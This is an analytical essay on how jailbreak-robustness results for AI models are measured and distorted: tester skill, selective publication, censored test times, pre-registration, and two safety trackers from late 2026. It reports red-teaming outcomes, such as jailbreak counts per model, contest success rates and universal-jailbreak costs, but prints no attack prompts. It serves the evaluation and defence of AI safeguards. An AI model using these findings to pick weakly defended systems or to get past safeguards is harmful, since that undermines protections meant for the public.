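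A developer's choice of tester can matter as much as its decision to invite one. UK AISI found a first jailbreak in Fable 5's cyber safeguards within hours, while the contracted firm 10a Labs found none in about 20 hours on a single task. A developer that replaced its strongest tester with a weaker one would probably get better results even if its safeguards had not improved.

Testers' experience with particular models can also skew results. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, warned that red-teamers familiar with certain models could tailor jailbreaks to those models' known weaknesses. It had its red-teamers practise on three commercial models outside its leaderboard and excluded the 212 practice prompts from the results. If red-teamers have had months to learn an old model but only days to learn a new one, the new one will look more resistant to jailbreaks than it is.

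Attackers also differ greatly in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, includes a contest from November 2026 with 4,508 participants. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, got past any model's safeguards, but together they did so 157,308 times. A model's score in such a contest depends heavily on how much time the successful participants spend attacking it.

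The choice of tester could explain many of the null results in system cards. But it is a poor explanation for UK AISI's fortyfold increase, because the institute's own experts attacked both systems.

### Which results reach the public

People who find a jailbreak have a reason to publish it, and journalists have a reason to cover it, but few people write about failed attempts. This makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Confidentiality agreements and security concerns can have the opposite effect by keeping serious failures out of the public record.

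The most visible failure can mislead even specialists, as the suspension of Fable 5 shows. Hall (2026) wrote *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* on behalf of Mozilla's bug-bounty programme 0DIN, which was testing the model at the time. The article, written four days after the suspension, named a viral jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator as the cause. Anthropic later attributed the government's decision to the report from Amazon's researchers, which the public apparently hadn't seen.

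A change in what people publish can create a false trend by itself. In a hypothetical example, testers run ten tests in 2024 and ten in 2026, with five failures and five null results each year. In 2024, they publish 90% of the failures and 20% of the null results, so on average 82% of published tests report a failure. By 2026, contracts have reduced the share of failures published to 40%, while companies publish 60% of the null results in their system cards. The share of published tests that report a failure falls to 40%, though the safeguards are as strong as before.

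Something like this may have happened, since system cards now describe many more outside tests than they used to. But developers also publish some bad news. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 included UK AISI's partial success and the Firefox exploit from Trajectory Labs. Selective publication also can't explain UK AISI's finding of a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, because that finding covers both successes and failures. The effect is strongest for informal evidence, such as how often new jailbreaks appear in the news.

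### Three days with Fable 5

0DIN keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and runs it against each new model at release. Hall reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch, so Hall called 11 a minimum and expected the number to rise once access returned.

The short window could explain the entire drop from 91 to 11 if every model's count grew steadily with time. At 11 jailbreaks every three days, Fable 5 would have reached 91 after about 25 days. But a program that works through an existing catalogue finds most of its successes immediately, and Hall writes that 0DIN completed its run before Anthropic cut off access. If so, extra time would mainly have allowed people to develop new jailbreaks, and 11 would be a fair count of the catalogued ones that worked.

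The comparison would still be unfair if the counts for the two Opus models include jailbreaks discovered after those models were released. Hall's article specifies neither this nor the catalogue's size. If 130 successes came from a catalogue of 150, Opus 4.7 had almost no protection against known attacks, whereas 130 out of 5,000 would mean it blocked nearly all of them. Counting each model's jailbreaks after the same number of hours, from a catalogue of stated size, would remove most of the doubt.

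The catalogue is also biased towards newer models. It lists jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, and 0DIN's researchers are supposed to disclose them responsibly, so developers may have had time to block them before the next release. The drop from 130 to 11 is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic has become better at blocking known jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that it has become better at stopping attackers who adapt to its defences.

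### Tests that end before the system breaks

Short tests often produce censored results, which give only a lower bound, and evaluators can easily distort an average by mishandling them.

In an invented example, a team breaks five systems in 2024, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours, an average of 6. In 2026, it tests five new systems and spends up to 40 hours on each. It breaks three of them, after 5, 10 and 20 hours, but would have needed 60 and 155 hours to break the other two. The table shows four ways of calculating the average for 2026.

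| Treatment of the two unbroken systems | Average for 2026 | Apparent increase since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 11.7 hours | 1.9 times |
| Count them as broken at 40 hours | 23 hours | 3.8 times |
| Divide all hours of testing by the number of breaks | 38.3 hours | 6.4 times |
| Use the true times, which the team doesn't know | 50 hours | 8.3 times |

Leaving out the unbroken systems is the worst choice because it removes the systems that resisted longest. Counting them as broken at 40 hours is better, but the resulting estimate is still too low. The third method uses all the information, and it works well if each hour of testing has the same chance of breaking the system. A median is often simpler. In this example it is 20 hours, whether the two unbroken systems needed 41 hours or 4,000.

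An average of the times UK AISI took to find universal cyber jailbreaks would have the same flaw. It would include GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 but leave out Fable 5, because the institute had found no such jailbreak for it by launch.

Both common mistakes make progress look smaller than it is, but growing testing budgets can produce a false improvement. If testers give up after 10 hours in 2024 and after 40 hours in 2026, the lower bound for an unbreakable system will rise fourfold even though the system hasn't changed.

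A lower bound can also be less certain than it sounds. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* lists the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as more than $14,200, because the search never succeeded. If the failed search cost that much and its attempts were independent, it would still have had a 5% chance of finding nothing even if the average cost of finding a jailbreak were about $4,700. A cautious estimate of the gap with Grok 4.5, for which the cost was $58, is therefore about 80-fold rather than 240-fold, which is still far too large to attribute to chance.

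### Comparisons under identical conditions

Selection effects can distort results least when one team runs the same attacks on every system, with the same budget and standard of success. FAR.AI compared four models this way. Two failed hundreds of times and the other two never did, a difference that neither the choice of tester nor selective publication can explain.

Anthropic's comparison between its own models holds up nearly as well. Choosing the best of several classifiers might have made Fable 5 look better by a few points, but the automated red-teamer's success rates on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 differed by about 50 points. The more serious reason for doubt is still that Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on attacks similar to those in the test.

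Even when models are tested under identical conditions, the choice of attacks can affect the results. FAR.AI used publicly documented jailbreak techniques, which favours companies that have concentrated on defending against them. Unpublished attacks might have narrowed the gap or even changed the ranking.

The fortyfold increase is less certain. One institute measured both systems to a similar standard, which rules out several alternative explanations, but readers don't know why it chose those two. Claims about the whole industry are even weaker. The evidence supports a real improvement in the best-protected systems and subjects, but readers can infer little from it about the average system.

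### Designs that could separate the explanations

Evaluators could remove much of the remaining doubt by choosing which systems to test before they see any results. They could follow the default product of each major developer in several domains, including poorly defended ones. Governments measure inflation in a similar way, by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods so that changes in what shoppers buy don't distort the average. When a developer replaces a model, evaluators would test the old and new versions in the same month to connect the two series of results.

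Testing old systems again with new attacks would separate better safeguards from better attackers. The table gives invented attack success rates.

| | 2025 attacks | New attacks from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 system | 60% | 90% |
| 2026 system | 10% | 60% |

The 2026 system is clearly stronger than the older one, since the new attacks succeed 60% of the time against it and 90% against the older system. Testers usually attack each system with the methods of its own year, so they would record 60% in both years and conclude that nothing had changed. If the new attacks had succeeded 88% of the time against the 2026 system, the old attacks' 10% success rate against it would mean only that the developer had blocked those particular attacks.

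This design is easy to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy. It is much harder to apply to commercial products, because developers retire models and adjust classifiers without notice. Developers would have to preserve working copies of old configurations, including the classifiers, and let evaluators attack those copies.

Pre-registering the testing budget would help. Before starting, testers would publish how many hours or attempts they plan to use, what will count as a break and when they will stop. Otherwise a team can quit early on a system that seems too hard to break, or continue a little longer on one that seems close to failing.

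Assigning testers at random would keep the best ones from being systematically placed on particular systems. Good red-teamers are scarce, so each one could attack both an old and a new system. A coin toss could decide the order, since testers may use what they learned on the first system to attack the second.

How many tests this would take depends on the size of the change. Suppose each hour has a constant chance of success, and evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the average time to break the new system is $r$ times that of the old one, the number of breaks they need across both systems is roughly

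$$\frac{31.4}{(\ln r)^2}.$$

Detecting a tenfold increase in the time experts need to break a system takes about 6 breaks, and detecting a doubling takes about 65. If the old system takes 10 hours to break and the new one takes 20, those 65 breaks would require nearly 1,000 hours of expert work. Small expert studies can therefore detect large improvements but will usually miss modest ones.

Testers could address selective publication by listing each test in a public register before it begins, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Readers could then count the tests that never produced a report. Testers could record in the register that a result exists without revealing how a jailbreak works.

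Outside testers also need to decide whether to repeat the developer's test or design their own. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first approach confirmation, which may include replication, and the second robustness assessment. Doing both would show why a score had fallen. Suppose a developer reports that its system blocks 98% of attacks. If an exact replication on fresh examples gives 90%, the likely cause of the drop is luck or selection of the best version. If the replication also gives 98% but an independent method gives 40%, the developer's test was too narrow.

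### Two trackers from late 2026

Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the Fable 5 bounties, has published results for 54 models on its tests of chemical and biological safeguards. It says it runs its benchmarks on each new release and publishes every result. This is close to a fixed panel and leaves less room for selective publication than a developer's system card does. Gray Swan also keeps the test questions private so they don't end up in training data.

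Each model gets the same budget on a given test, but that budget can be small. The headline figures for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which for biology was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The news site iAfrica reports that the tracker also found that these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. The single-attempt figures therefore can't show whether a determined attacker now needs more time than before, and the ranking might change with a larger budget.

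Gray Swan collects new attacks through public contests in which participants don't know which model they are attacking, so they can't choose targets by reputation. Anonymity is still weaker than random assignment if participants can concentrate on whichever model fails first. In the November contest, success rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts on the most resistant model to 11.4% on the least. These rates are useful for comparing models within one contest, but the next contest may attract different participants.

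The tracker can measure progress over time only if Gray Swan tests old models again whenever it changes the attacks. Gray Swan already has a second version of its prompt injection benchmark, and a model's score on that version can't be compared with another model's score on the first.

Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan uses data from its contests to train the attack and filtering software it sells. A customer that strengthens its model with this software might do better on the tracker than against attackers who use other methods. Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.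 The results give this some support. Nvidia helped develop 12 of Gray Swan's new benchmarks, but an Nvidia model still had the worst score for prompt injection, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks.

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. A developer therefore can't get a high score just by blocking everything, a problem that Gray Swan's misuse figures don't correct for. The launch article keeps the original results separate from the live leaderboard, which gives later researchers a dated baseline.

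Four of the index's five parts are public evaluations that developers can train on, so a rising score may partly reflect familiarity with the questions. The fifth uses common jailbreak techniques, with more sophisticated ones planned for later versions. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse. Developers have probably worked hardest on preventing these, so the index may show more progress than a broader test would.

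Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because an attacker can remove the classifiers from an open model, but it means that the gap between closed and open models compares a whole system with a model alone. *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the Artificial Analysis index incorporates a risk classification that NVIDIA and Microsoft developed. Both companies release models, so they have an interest in which risks count, though they don't necessarily influence the scores.

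Both trackers should make it easier to see whether models are getting better at resisting common attacks. Neither headline score measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, so the trackers can't replace the kind of test that produced UK AISI's fortyfold figure. They can fill in the missing history only if developers still have the systems they offered in 2024 and 2025 and will let outsiders attack them again.
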